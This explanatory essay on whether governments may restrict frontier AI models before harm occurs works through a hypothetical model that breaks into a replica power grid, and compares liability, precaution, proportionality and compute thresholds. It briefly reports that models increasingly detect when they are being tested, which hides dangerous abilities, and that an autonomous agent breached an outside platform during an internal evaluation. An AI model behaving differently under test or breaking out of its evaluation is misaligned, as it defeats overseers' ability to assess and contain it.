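# Restricting Powerful AI Systems Before Harm Occurs: Justification, Proportionality and Review Procedures

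## What it means to restrict a powerful AI system before it causes harm

A prior restriction on an AI system is a limit on developing, releasing or using it that a government sets before the system has hurt anyone. Governments have long restricted medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors this way, but the practice is new for the most capable AI models and its rules are unsettled. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the United States Congress was weighing proposals ranging from mandatory incident reports to a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence.

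In a hypothetical case, called "the disputed model" here, a developer has finished training a general-purpose model and plans to release it in four weeks. An independent evaluator (an outside body that tests models or audits their developers) builds a replica of a power company's computer network, isolated from the internet, and has the model attack it. In 6 of 20 attempts, the model breaks in and reaches the controls that can cut off the power. The developer disputes the result. Its engineers say that the replica lacked the alarms and staff of a real network, that the evaluator had switched off safeguards the released version would have, and that a skilled attacker could do as much with tools already on the market. The case raises the question of whether the government may hold the model back when no one has been harmed.

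The developer may be acting in good faith. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in practice. Such tests often seem to overstate what a model can do in real use, which supports the developer's argument. But models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and testers can miss dangerous abilities as a result. So 6 in 20 might be too high or too low.

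### Frontier models and the harms people fear

The disputed model is a frontier model, which means a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time, so a model that qualified two years ago may not qualify now. Definitions differ on how to identify one. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, uses capability and sets no fixed amount of training computation. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) includes models that could have dangerous capabilities as well as those that do, because many of the precautions it proposes have to be taken before anyone knows whether a model has them. Under that definition, the developer cannot escape regulation merely by casting doubt on the tests. Anderljung and colleagues concede that their wording is too imprecise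 for a regulator to use.

Legislators therefore look for a trigger, a measurable condition that brings a duty or restriction into force. The usual candidates are training computation, revenue and test results. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would apply to systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). An operator is anyone who develops a system, releases it or runs it for others. Anyone with the accounts can check these figures, and a developer knows well ahead whether it will cross the thresholds, but they are a rough proxy for danger. The disputed model would fall outside the bill whatever the evaluator had found, because it has earned nothing while no customer can use it.

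Bengio and colleagues sort the feared harms into three groups. In misuse, someone deliberately uses a model to cause harm, such as by committing fraud, launching a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. Malfunctions are unintended and range from faulty code to loss of control, where a system operates outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks are society-wide effects that arise when AI spreads through an economy, and they include lost jobs and a weakening of people's capacity to think and choose for themselves.

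The evaluator's tests point to misuse, but a malfunction could do similar damage. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation, according to Broadband Breakfast. The difference matters when a government chooses a remedy, because vetting customers helps against misuse but does not stop an agent from breaking out of its developer's own test.

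### Whose freedom is at stake

Restricting the disputed model would limit several freedoms. The developer wants to keep training the model, release it and sell access to it. Its researchers may want to publish how they built it. Customers want to use it, some of them for safety reasons. Suppose a security firm wants to run the model on hospital networks to find weak points before an attacker does. Anderljung and colleagues observe that automated discovery of software flaws could help defence more than attack, provided defenders find and patch the flaws faster than attackers exploit them. If the government stops the release, the hospitals remain exposed to attacks through flaws the model would have found. The decision therefore involves safety risks on both sides, as well as the company's profits.

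The law protects these freedoms to different degrees. In *Governing AI R&D*, a study of how US courts might receive AI regulation, Mark and Scher (2025) trace the developer's interest mainly to the model's commercial value. US courts let legislatures restrict such economic interests if the rule is rationally connected to a legitimate aim, and Mark and Scher find no constitutional right to technological innovation. Publishing has stronger protection against prior restraints, which are government bans or permit requirements that apply to expression before publication. Courts presume that an outright ban of this kind is unlawful. It is unsettled whether this protection extends to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and the model runs on, but Mark and Scher think it probably does not.

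A developer can release a model by keeping it on its own computers and letting customers send requests to it, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. The developer can cut off hosted access later. Nobody can recall published weights, as Bengio and colleagues point out, and users can remove the safeguards from them more easily. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the four weeks before release may be the only time when a restriction achieves much.

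### Acting beforehand or paying afterwards

The main alternative to prior restriction is liability. The state lets the developer release the model and makes it pay if the model contributes to harm. In an economic analysis of accident law, Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, named four things that bear on the choice:

- whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk
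- whether the party at fault could pay for all the harm
- whether it would face a lawsuit at all
- what each method costs to administer

For the disputed model, some of these considerations favour liability after harm and others favour restriction beforehand. The developer probably knows its model better than any ministry does, which favours leaving the decision with the developer and holding it liable later. But a long power cut across a region could cost more than the whole company is worth, and a firm that can lose only what it owns has too little reason to guard against a loss ten times as large. Victims may also never sue, because the attackers would hide and it would be hard to prove that this model, rather than some other tool, had made the attack possible. Administrative cost favours liability, since courts act only after an accident, whereas an inspectorate must examine harmless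 models too.

Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, concludes that neither liability nor regulation is necessarily better, and that society generally benefits from using both together. Regulators lack perfect information, and the threat of a suit deters less when defendants might not be sued or might be unable to pay in full.

Some scholars think the debate about AI has focused too much on prevention. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) holds that even sophisticated advance rules cannot reliably anticipate harms that appear only once a system is in use, and that researchers have neglected who is responsible for an injury and how victims get compensation. In the case of the disputed model, the evaluator tested an attack on a power company, so a restriction written around that test would miss harm that came through a bank. This is a good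 reason to keep liability in place alongside any restriction, but a much weaker reason for the government to ignore a danger that somebody has already found.

Governments have often waited for an accident before regulating. Mark and Scher give the example of the United States, which created the Federal Aviation Administration in response to the collision of two airliners over the Grand Canyon in 1956. They argue that with badly controlled AI, a response after the event may come too late. Waiting does yield evidence, however, which creates what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data leaves people exposed in the meantime.

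### From disclosure to a ban

Prior restriction includes much more than prohibition. The forms below are listed roughly from lightest to heaviest, and the last column applies each to the invented case.

| Form | What it involves | The disputed model |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The operator must give the regulator or the public certain facts, such as test results and incidents | The developer publishes the 6-in-20 result with its objections and releases on schedule |
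| Testing | The operator must run specified tests | The developer repeats the attack on a more realistic network before it decides |
| Audit | An independent evaluator examines the model or the developer's safety practices | The evaluator gets the developer's records and checks whether the promised safeguards work |
| Conditions on use | The operator may release the model only to certain users or for certain purposes | Vetted security firms get full access, and everyone else gets a version that refuses to attack networks |
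| Stop order | An official or a court suspends the release or use of a particular model | The release halts while the parties argue over the tests |
| Licence | No one may train, release or use a covered model without official permission | The developer applies, and waits for an answer |
| Ban | The law forbids a class of systems or activities outright | No evidence that the developer could offer would help |

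Developers subject to disclosure, testing or audit requirements still decide whether to release a model. A stop order takes that decision away for one model, and a licensing requirement takes it away for every model the rule covers. This ranking from least to most restrictive is only approximate, because a licence granted within a week may burden a company less than a stop order that lasts a year.

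A licence regime is in principle a heavier restriction than a power to issue stop orders, because it makes release unlawful until the government gives permission. With only stop orders, release is lawful until the government intervenes, so a disputed model can be released if an overworked office fails to act. Under licensing, the same failure would keep the model from release. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) reports that OpenAI's chief executive supported licences before the US Senate. Licences can apply at different stages. Mark and Scher discuss approval regulation, a licence regime in which applicants must first demonstrate safety, as makers of medicines do, and consider applying it to training, the publication of weights and hosted access. Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licences for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other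 approaches look inadequate.

Stop orders differ mainly in who may issue them. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security issue them. A draft bill from the developer Anthropic, summarised in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), would let only a federal judge halt a model, at the request of the Department of Commerce. The judge would need to find a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An attack on a power grid could well do damage on that scale. The two sides would dispute whether six successes against a replica make the risk foreseeable and near-term.

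Most real proposals combine several forms of restriction. For harms that may spread widely and be hard to reverse, the World Internet Conference recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, setting thresholds in advance, and keeping the ability to withdraw an update or shut the system down at any time. AP reports that some members of Congress want AI companies to preserve a "kill switch" for the same purpose. An order to stop would have little effect if the operator had no technical means of obeying it. The accord that the heads of several leading AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 is voluntary, so it is not a restriction in the sense used here.

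### Whether to restrict, and by what procedure

Whatever form a restriction takes, it can be right or wrong in substance, meaning whether the danger justifies it, and in procedure, meaning who decides, on what evidence, and after hearing whom. In US law, procedural due process is the notice, reasons, hearing and impartial decision that the state owes to a party whose liberty or property it limits. Mark and Scher draw three requirements from the Supreme Court's cases: notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. They distinguish these from substantive due process, which protects a small number of fundamental rights even when the hearing is fair.

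Suppose the evaluator was right about the disputed model, and a second round of tests would have confirmed it. Suppose also that an official who owns shares in a rival company forbids the release by telephone, and the developer gets no written reasons, no access to the test records and no way to appeal. Holding the model back was the correct decision, but the developer still has a legitimate complaint. So does the public, which cannot tell this order from one that punishes a company for its politics. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, has taken a similar view of the export controls that removed two Anthropic models from public access in June 2026. Its *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* grants that the action may have been legitimate, but objects to the secrecy around it and calls for court review of any such order.

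In the reverse case, the procedure is fair but the restriction goes too far. The developer gets proper notice, the full test records, a hearing before a judge with no stake in the outcome, a reasoned judgment and an appeal. The judge forbids all use of the model, even though evidence at the hearing showed that allowing only vetted security firms to use it would have removed nearly all of the danger. The hospitals now go without the help those firms could have given them.

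Even after a fair hearing with every expert, a judge may be unable to say whether the replica resembled a real network closely enough. The burden of proof, the rule that determines who loses if the evidence does not settle the question, then decides the case. On the same evidence, the developer can release the model if the government bears the burden, but not if the developer bears it.

Procedural and substantive mistakes also need different remedies. A court that finds the midnight order unfair can set it aside without deciding anything about the model, and the government may reissue it a week later, this time with reasons and through an official who owns no shares. Correcting the judge's total ban requires someone with the power to narrow it, because a second hearing of the same kind could repeat the error.

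## Deciding whether a threat justifies restriction

### Harm to others and the sale of poisons

The usual starting point is the harm principle from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which holds that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others, and never merely for that person's own good. A long power cut would hurt people who had no part in releasing or using the disputed model, so the government has a kind of reason for restricting it that the principle accepts, but this does not show that the reason is sufficient.

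In the essay's fifth chapter, Mill explained that only damage to others, or the "probability of damage", can justify interference, but that it does not always do so. A candidate who wins a competitive examination disappoints the losers, but society gives them no right to protection from this. By the same reasoning, expecting to lose customers would not entitle a rival company to demand a restriction on the disputed model.

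Mill accepted that governments should try to prevent crimes, but he thought they could abuse this power far more easily than the power to punish, because an official can fairly describe almost any freedom as making some crime easier. This problem is serious for general-purpose AI, because a model that writes software and explains chemistry makes many crimes slightly easier. If that were enough to justify restriction, the government could restrict every model on the market.

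Mill's main example was the sale of poisons. If people bought poison only to commit murder, the state could ban it, but people also need it for useful purposes. Mill therefore looked for measures that would obstruct a murderer without much burden on anyone else. He approved of warning labels, since no buyer can want to be ignorant of the danger. He rejected requiring every buyer to have a doctor's certificate, because this would always add expense and sometimes make the poison impossible to get. He preferred a register in which the seller would write down the time of sale, the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. This would take an honest buyer only a few minutes and make it much harder for a poisoner to escape detection.

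The developer could keep a similar register for the disputed model by checking who its customers are and recording what they do. But a register deters people only if the police can use it to find the culprit afterwards. It does little against an attacker who works from abroad under a stolen identity, and nothing once the developer has published the weights. A register is also adequate only if society can bear the crimes it fails to deter. Where detection is unlikely or the loss would be enormous, Mill's reasoning seems to support a stronger measure.

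Mill also cared about whose liberty a restriction limits. He regarded selling as a social act that society may in principle control, and he defended free trade because it produced cheap and good products, not because sellers had a right to it. He objected to limits on poison sales because they interfered with the buyer's liberty. So the hospitals that want to use the disputed model to check their networks have a stronger complaint than its developer does.

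Another of Mill's examples concerns a traveller who risks only himself. If a bridge is risky but not certain to collapse, Mill thought, an official should warn the traveller and then let him cross. The example does not count against restriction in the power company case, because the people who depend on the company have not agreed to any risk and a warning would be of little use to them.

### Who should receive compensation

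Mill did not say how probable a harm must be. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick (1974) showed why this is hard to settle for anyone who believes in natural rights, which people hold independently of any government. In that tradition, stealing even a single pin violates the owner's rights, so no harm is too small to count. There is therefore no obvious value of probability multiplied by harm at which a risky act becomes a violation. Nozick found it difficult to imagine a principled place to draw the line.

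Nozick considered letting people take risks if they compensate anyone they hurt. This fails if they could not pay. A society could forbid the activity to anyone without enough money or insurance, but it would then restrict many people who would never have hurt anybody. Nozick's example was a driver with epilepsy, who might drive all his life without an accident. Nobody can tell beforehand which drivers will never cause an accident, and Nozick asked why the driver should bear the full burden of other people's ignorance.

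Nozick's answer was a principle of compensation. People may forbid an act that only might harm them, but if the ban puts someone at a disadvantage, they must compensate that person, for example by paying for taxis for someone they forbid to drive. One objection is that either they have a right to forbid the act and owe nothing, or they have no such right and should not forbid it. Nozick replied that they might have a right to forbid it only if they pay.

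The developer of the disputed model is not necessarily owed compensation. Nozick asked whether neighbours who stop a manufacturer from using an efficient but very risky process must pay for the profit it loses, and answered, "Surely not." The manufacturer has other ways to make money, and losing the most profitable one does not put it at a disadvantage compared with the normal situation. The developer can likewise go on selling its older models. Nozick allowed that the answer might differ for someone who had no other way to earn a living, which could strengthen the claim of a small firm with one product. If the government let banks use the model but not hospitals, the hospitals could have a better claim than either company.

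Requiring compensation also works as a check on bad restrictions. If the people under a ban would lose more than everyone else gained, Nozick expected the others to be unwilling to compensate them, so the ban would not go ahead. A government that restricts without paying compensation does not face this check, so it may underestimate the losses its restrictions cause.

### Coercing people for what they might do

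The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone claimed that preventive justice was better than punishing justice in every respect. The Oxford Faculty of Law's *Preventive Justice Project* contrasts this confidence with the work of Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner, whose book *Preventive Justice* (2014) examines how states coerce people who have not yet done harm. These include detention before trial, counterterrorism measures and controls on people with contagious diseases. Ashworth and Zedner hold that the state has a duty to protect people and a duty of justice, which requires it to respect individual rights. Carvalho's *Review of Preventive Justice* (2015) reports their concern that protection usually takes priority when the two conflict.

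There are good reasons to be suspicious of such coercion. A preventive order rests on a prediction, whereas a criminal trial concerns something the accused did. The person under the order cannot prove he would have obeyed the law, and if nothing happens, the authorities can claim the order worked. The order also treats someone who could still choose to do right as though he had already chosen to do wrong. UKRI's *Preventive Justice*, the British public funder's description of a research project, draws attention to civil orders that carry severe criminal penalties for breach. These orders can burden a person much as punishment does, without a criminal defendant's protections.

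Much of this objection does not apply to a product. An order against the disputed model would not be a judgment of anyone's character, just as governments keep untested medicines off the market without accusing the manufacturers of anything. The evidence is what the software did in 20 attempts, which another tester can repeat. The company would lose time and income, but nobody would go to prison.

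Some of the objection remains, though. The developer may have obeyed every law and still lose its sales because of crimes that strangers might commit. If a model never reaches the market, nobody can observe whether it would have been harmless, which is one reason to let the operator contest the evidence, either before the order or soon after it. Some restrictions on a product also involve judging people. If the developer may sell only to vetted customers and turns away a researcher because of her nationality, she is in much the same position as someone under a preventive order.

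The objection is weaker when someone has already caused harm. Mill thought the law could place special restrictions on a person who had committed violence while drunk. A government would have similar grounds to supervise a developer more closely if its AI agents had already broken into another company's systems.

Carvalho's main criticism of Ashworth and Zedner is that they extend principles made for punishment to prevention without examining closely enough why prevention seems legitimate. It may seem legitimate partly because it protects liberty, since people need some security before they can live as they choose. If so, giving an AI developer every protection a criminal defendant has would neglect the freedom of the people whose electricity is at risk.

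### When the threat of a lawsuit is not enough

Even if a danger is real and a restriction would wrong nobody, the prospect of paying damages might make the developer careful enough without one. The four considerations in Shavell's 1984 article help to show when it would. His later survey, *Liability for Accidents* (2008), gives the mathematics. Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm. Society is best off when x + p(x)h is as small as possible. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, even if it was careful, so its expected total cost is also x + p(x)h. It therefore chooses the level of care that is best for society, and no regulator has to work out what that level is.

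This no longer holds if the company's assets, A, are worth less than h. The company cannot lose more than A, so it minimises x + p(x)A instead. Suppose the developer of the disputed model is worth $10 billion, a blackout would cost $100 billion, and a $200 million safeguard would lower the probability of a blackout by one percentage point. The safeguard would save society $1 billion on average, but it would save the developer only $100 million, so the developer has no financial reason to buy it. Shavell calls this the judgment-proof problem.

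Some AI developers are worth far more than $10 billion and could pay for the damage from a blackout. But Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?* argues that if an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt the company that made it and exhaust any plausible insurance, and that after human extinction there would be nobody to sue.

Liability also fails when victims do not sue. Nozick imagined a polluter that costs every person in the United States 20 cents. The total is tens of millions of dollars, but no individual would go to court over so little, so he suggested group lawsuits. For cases where the culprit is hard to identify, Shavell proposed raising the damages. If victims succeed only one time in ten, a court should award ten times the harm, so that the company expects to pay the right amount on average. For a $100 billion blackout, the award would be $1 trillion. The developer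 could not pay even the original $100 billion, so the judgment-proof problem undermines this remedy.

*Restraining ChatGPT* (Sarel 2023) applied Shavell's four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation to OpenAI's chatbot. It found that three favoured liability: administrative costs, the developer's ability to pay, if it was rich enough, and the developer's superior knowledge, although people often cite unequal knowledge as a reason to regulate AI. Only the risk that developers would escape lawsuits favoured regulation. Sarel's running example, however, was a lawyer who trusts the chatbot's wrong answer about the sale of stolen goods and damages a client's case. An attack that caused a regional blackout would do far more damage, and the attackers might be impossible to trace. The government may also know things that the developer does not, such as which groups are planning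 attacks and where the power grid is weak.

Another weakness arises under negligence, the more common rule, which makes a company pay only if it took less care than the courts require. Shavell points out that courts look at how carefully someone acted, but generally not at how much of the activity they did. A developer could follow every accepted safety practice and still owe nothing for harm caused by a model that nobody should have released.

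Better liability law would help with some of this. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that courts extend negligence to cases where a model causes economic or emotional injury by behaving much as a serious human wrongdoer would. The Noema essay argues for strict liability, comparing frontier AI development to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite. Under strict liability, a developer would have to pay for harm caused by a model that was too dangerous to release, even if the developer had been careful. But neither reform would enable a bankrupt company to pay damages. Shavell lists minimum asset requirements among the possible solutions, but barring developers without enough assets from releasing models is itself a restriction imposed before harm occurs.

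In the 1984 article, Shavell concluded that liability suits the typical accident, while activities with significant hazards to health or the environment call for direct constraints. One AI model can pose both kinds of risk. A lawsuit can remedy the harm if the model gives a lawyer bad advice, but probably not if it helps someone cut off a region's electricity.

### Precaution and its paradox

Shavell's equations require a probability of harm, and for many AI dangers nobody has a reliable one. The precautionary principle is meant for such cases. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, contains a weak version. It provides that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment.

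Stronger versions of the precautionary principle require regulation even when nobody can show that significant harm is likely, and they place the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argued that a principle this strong is "literally paralyzing" because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. In the case of the disputed model, the strong principle forbids release because the developer cannot prove that release would be safe. It also forbids withholding the model, because the hospitals would stay exposed and the government cannot prove that withholding it would be safe.

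In the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein still accepted that it can make sense to spend money to guard against a small chance of complete disaster. The difficulty is finding a version of the precautionary principle that gives definite advice without forbidding everything.

Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) acknowledges that the principle is notoriously hard to define. According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, his solution is that a usable version must specify the harm, how strong the evidence for it must be, and what precaution to take. The precaution must also be proportional, which requires that it be consistent (the same version must not also recommend against it) and efficient (it must be the least costly of the consistent precautions).

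A version of this kind might require preventing the disputed model from being used to disable a power grid or a hospital if tests that others can repeat show that it can do so. If the government responds with a total ban, but equally good tests show that the ban would leave hospitals open to crippling attacks, the same rule counts against the ban, which then fails on consistency. Limiting access to vetted security firms could pass, because it would keep the model from most attackers while letting hospitals find their weak points. If the ban's danger to hospitals is only conjecture, the ban may be consistent, but it would still have to be the least burdensome option that works.

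This answers Sunstein's charge of paralysis but leaves a great deal to whoever writes the rule. An official who wants to restrict AI can ask for only weak evidence, while a developer who opposes restriction can ask for evidence nobody could produce. Philosophers also disagree about whether precautionary rules are rational at all. *General Cautions about Precaution* (Stewart, 2021) describes the dispute over Martin Peterson's argument that such rules conflict with attractive principles of rational choice. Critics reply that he relied on overly restrictive assumptions.

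### The case for going ahead

The philosopher Max More proposed a proactionary principle as an alternative to the precautionary one. It gives great weight to people's freedom to innovate and requires anyone proposing a restriction to count the benefits that would be lost as well as the harm averted. More argues that halting an activity also halts learning, so precaution can prolong the uncertainty that prompted it. Doctors discovered some blood groups only because they were already giving transfusions. After a patient died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999, US regulators imposed restrictions that, in More's view, set the field back by years. He thought regulators could have improved informed consent or added safeguards while research continued.

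More is right that delay can do harm, and restricting the disputed model could lead to deaths if it left hospitals unprotected. But people can learn from a mistake only if they survive it and can act differently afterwards. The Pennsylvania trial exposed a small number of patients who had enrolled in it, and the doctors could stop it. A developer that hosts its model can also withdraw it, and can monitor how people use it in the meantime, but one that publishes the weights can do neither. More's argument therefore supports a gradual, supervised release much better than it supports publishing the weights.

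In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead recommend resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, and they think people can stay in control without drastic intervention. They doubt that developers can make a model safe in itself, because whether an action is harmful often depends on facts unavailable to the model. A marketing department and a fraudster might make the same request for a persuasive email, so Narayanan and Kapoor would rather improve the filters that catch fraudulent emails. They also warn that restricting powerful AI to a few developers would be hard to enforce and would make those developers single points of failure.

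Under their approach, the government would respond to the disputed model by helping power companies repair their networks, train staff and keep manual controls. Unlike a restriction on one developer, these measures would also protect against attackers who used another model or no model at all.

This approach can be too slow. The developer plans to release the model in four weeks, and replacing the equipment in a power grid can take years. Even if ordinary businesses adopt the model slowly, a criminal group can start using it the day it comes out. Resilience also does not help against a loss from which a society could not recover. A temporary restriction could give the power companies time to fix the weaknesses that the evaluator found. Resilience and restriction conflict mainly when they compete for the same money or when a government uses one as an excuse to neglect the other.

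### Calculating a threshold

The disagreement so far is partly about quantities, and a simple calculation shows which ones matter. Let p be the probability that the harm will occur if the government does nothing, e the share of the expected harm that a restriction would avert, L the loss if the harm occurs, and C the cost of the restriction, including the benefits that people would miss. The restriction is worth its cost if

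p × e × L > C

or, dividing both sides by e × L, if p is greater than C ÷ (e × L).

Suppose a blackout would cost $100 billion and restricting the disputed model would avert half of the expected harm. Then e × L is $50 billion. If the restriction costs $300 million, it is worthwhile when p is above 0.6%. If it costs $2 billion, perhaps because more customers have no good substitute, p must be above 4%.

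The model succeeded in 6 of the evaluator's 20 attempts, but it was attacking a replica and had been told to attack, so the result does not mean that p is 30%. To cause a real blackout, someone has to attempt the attack, get past the developer's safeguards and defeat a network with alarms and staff. If the chances of these steps are 20%, 50% and 10% in turn, p is 1%. The three figures are invented, but they show that the two sides could agree on the test result and still disagree about p by a factor of ten. At 1%, the restriction is worth $300 million but not $2 billion.

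The other quantities matter just as much. The threshold for restriction rises if the developer is right that attackers already have equally good tools, because a restriction then averts much less harm. It also rises if power companies become more resilient, because the loss is then smaller.

| Illustrative assumptions | Threshold for p if C is $300 million | Threshold for p if C is $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
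| Restriction averts half the harm; loss of $100 billion | 0.6% | 4% |
| Attackers have other tools, so it averts only a tenth | 3% | 20% |
| Better-prepared power companies halve the loss to $50 billion | 1.2% | 8% |

A restriction can pass the threshold and still be worse than an alternative. Suppose that p is 5%. A complete stop that costs $2 billion and averts half the harm saves $2.5 billion on average, for a net gain of $500 million. Limiting the model to vetted firms might cost $300 million and avert 40% of the harm, which saves $2 billion on average, for a net gain of $1.7 billion. The complete stop would be better only if p were above 17%. A government should therefore compare the alternatives before it picks one, as the legal test of proportionality also requires.

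The calculation has serious gaps. The first is that nobody knows p. Suppose experts think it is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. The average is about 5%, which would justify spending $2 billion on a restriction, but there is an even chance that nearly all of this money would be wasted. If a test could settle which figure was right while the developer held the model back, the government could restrict the model only if p were 10%, so the test would be worth up to about $975 million. Real tests are less conclusive, so they are worth less. Even so, deep uncertainty is often a better reason for a short delay than for either a ban or an immediate release.

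Irreversible losses cause a different problem, because no dollar figure properly represents human extinction. If an analyst sets L at $1 quadrillion, a restriction that costs $2 billion and averts half the harm is justified whenever p exceeds four in a million. Nobody can distinguish a probability that small from one a thousand times smaller, so the result depends almost entirely on a guess. The danger still matters, and Sunstein's allowance for spending against complete disaster still applies, but a government should ask for some evidence of how the disaster could happen before it justifies a restriction by the size of L. It should also consider whether it can undo its own choice. Nobody can take back published weights, whereas a government can lift a restriction later, though past governments have often been slow to do so.

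The formula also treats violations of rights like any other cost. It would allow the government to suppress a research paper if the benefits exceeded the costs, or allow a company to kill a few people if the profit were large enough. Most people think some of these things are wrong even then. The calculation is therefore most useful for choosing among restrictions that respect everyone's rights.

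Finally, a total does not show who bears the losses. A $2 billion cost affects one young company very differently from thousands of large customers sharing it, and the worst losses in a blackout might fall on patients who rely on electrical equipment at home. The developer would collect most of the profit from a release, while people who had never heard of the model would bear much of the risk. Nozick's principle gives the government a way to partly correct this imbalance. If the government keeps the model from the hospitals to protect everyone who uses the grid, it could pay for human experts to check the hospitals' networks instead and count that expense as part of C.

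## Measuring danger and matching oversight to it

### The proportionality test

European courts have an established method for deciding whether a restriction fits the danger behind it. Prussian administrative judges developed the proportionality test in the late nineteenth century to rein in the discretion that statutes gave the police, and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court later applied it to laws that limit basic rights. In European Union law it usually has four steps:

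- the restriction must pursue a legitimate aim
- it must be suitable, meaning that it can advance that aim
- it must be necessary, meaning that no less burdensome measure would achieve the aim
- it must strike a reasonable balance between the interests it protects and those it harms

US courts ask less of ordinary economic rules, but a US legislator can still put the same four questions to a draft law.

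Suppose the government orders the developer of the disputed model to hold it back indefinitely. Preventing a blackout is a legitimate aim. The order is suitable if it would make a blackout less likely, even if some danger remained, so the developer's claim about existing tools matters at this step.

An indefinite hold is harder to justify as necessary. The government could instead have the evaluator repeat the attack on a network with alarms and staff, or let the developer sell the model only to vetted security firms. A restriction normally fails the necessity step only if a less burdensome measure would protect people about as well. On the figures used earlier, vetted access averts 40% of the expected harm and a complete stop averts 50%, so the government could argue that vetted access is less effective. The question at the balance step is then whether averting another 10% of the expected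 harm is worth another $1.7 billion. The EU's Court of Justice often merges these two steps, depending on how much discretion it thinks a government should have.

A four-week hold for a second round of tests would be much easier to justify. It imposes a far smaller burden, and releasing the model to everyone in the meantime would expose people to the danger the tests are meant to measure.

### Four kinds of trigger

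A judge can go through these steps for one model, but a legislator must decide in advance which models and companies deserve scrutiny. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls regulation proportionate when a company's duties match the risk it creates, so that it can afford to comply and the burden does not curb innovation. Legislators usually approximate this with a threshold. US banks with at least $250 billion in assets, for example, face closer supervision from the Federal Reserve. Every threshold sets a sharp cutoff for a risk that rises gradually, and it relies on a quantity officials can measure.

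| Trigger | What it measures | How early it can act | What it misses | What it catches needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The number of calculations used to train a model | Before training, from the developer's estimate | Small models with dangerous abilities | Large models that are harmless |
| Company size | Staff, revenue or spending on AI | Before training | Small firms with dangerous models | Large firms that only experiment with AI |
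| Capability test | What the model can do in set tasks | During or after training | Abilities that the testers fail to bring out | Models that succeed only in artificial conditions |
| Incident | Harm or a near miss | After the event | Dangers that have not yet materialised | Models that played only a minor part |

The duties a trigger can impose depend on when it is measured. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a government cannot sensibly require special care over training data if the developer learns only after release that the rule applies. It also matters whether outsiders can check the figure, because if companies alone decide whether a law covers them, many may conclude that it does not.

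### Counting computation

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. In the United States, President Biden's executive order on AI, which his successor rescinded, used a threshold of 10^26, as did SB 1047, a California bill of 2024. 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would reach the EU threshold in about 12 days and the American one in just under four months.

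Legislators favour training compute as a measure because engineers have fairly authoritative ways to calculate it, developers can estimate it before training starts, and data centre operators can help officials check it. But it is a weak indicator of danger. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) found nothing in the scientific literature to suggest that models trained with more than 10^26 operations are especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Supporters of SB 1047 mostly defended the figure as a rough way to capture the next generation of frontier models.

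OpenAI's o1 models of 2024 exposed a weakness in this approach. OpenAI trained them to reason at length before answering, so their performance depended on the computation they used for each answer as well as on training. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, the small version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. A fixed threshold also covers more ordinary models as chips become cheaper, which leaves officials less time for the dangerous ones.

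Counting the operations is also difficult, because developers restart failed training runs and use existing models to generate data for new ones. Legislators have to decide whether the computation used for failed runs and data generation counts. Different states could decide differently, and a developer near the threshold would have a reason to count in whatever way put it below.

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute should never be the only trigger and works best as a simple first filter. The AI Act allows for other triggers. Officials can also consider a model's test results or its reach, such as whether it has 10,000 registered business users, and a scientific panel can alert them to models below the compute threshold. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) defend compute thresholds that trigger light duties. Wrongly requiring a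 developer to register its model creates only some unnecessary paperwork. But wrongly prohibiting a model's use could cost billions of dollars, and a count of operations is too weak a reason to take that risk.

### Regulating the developer or the model

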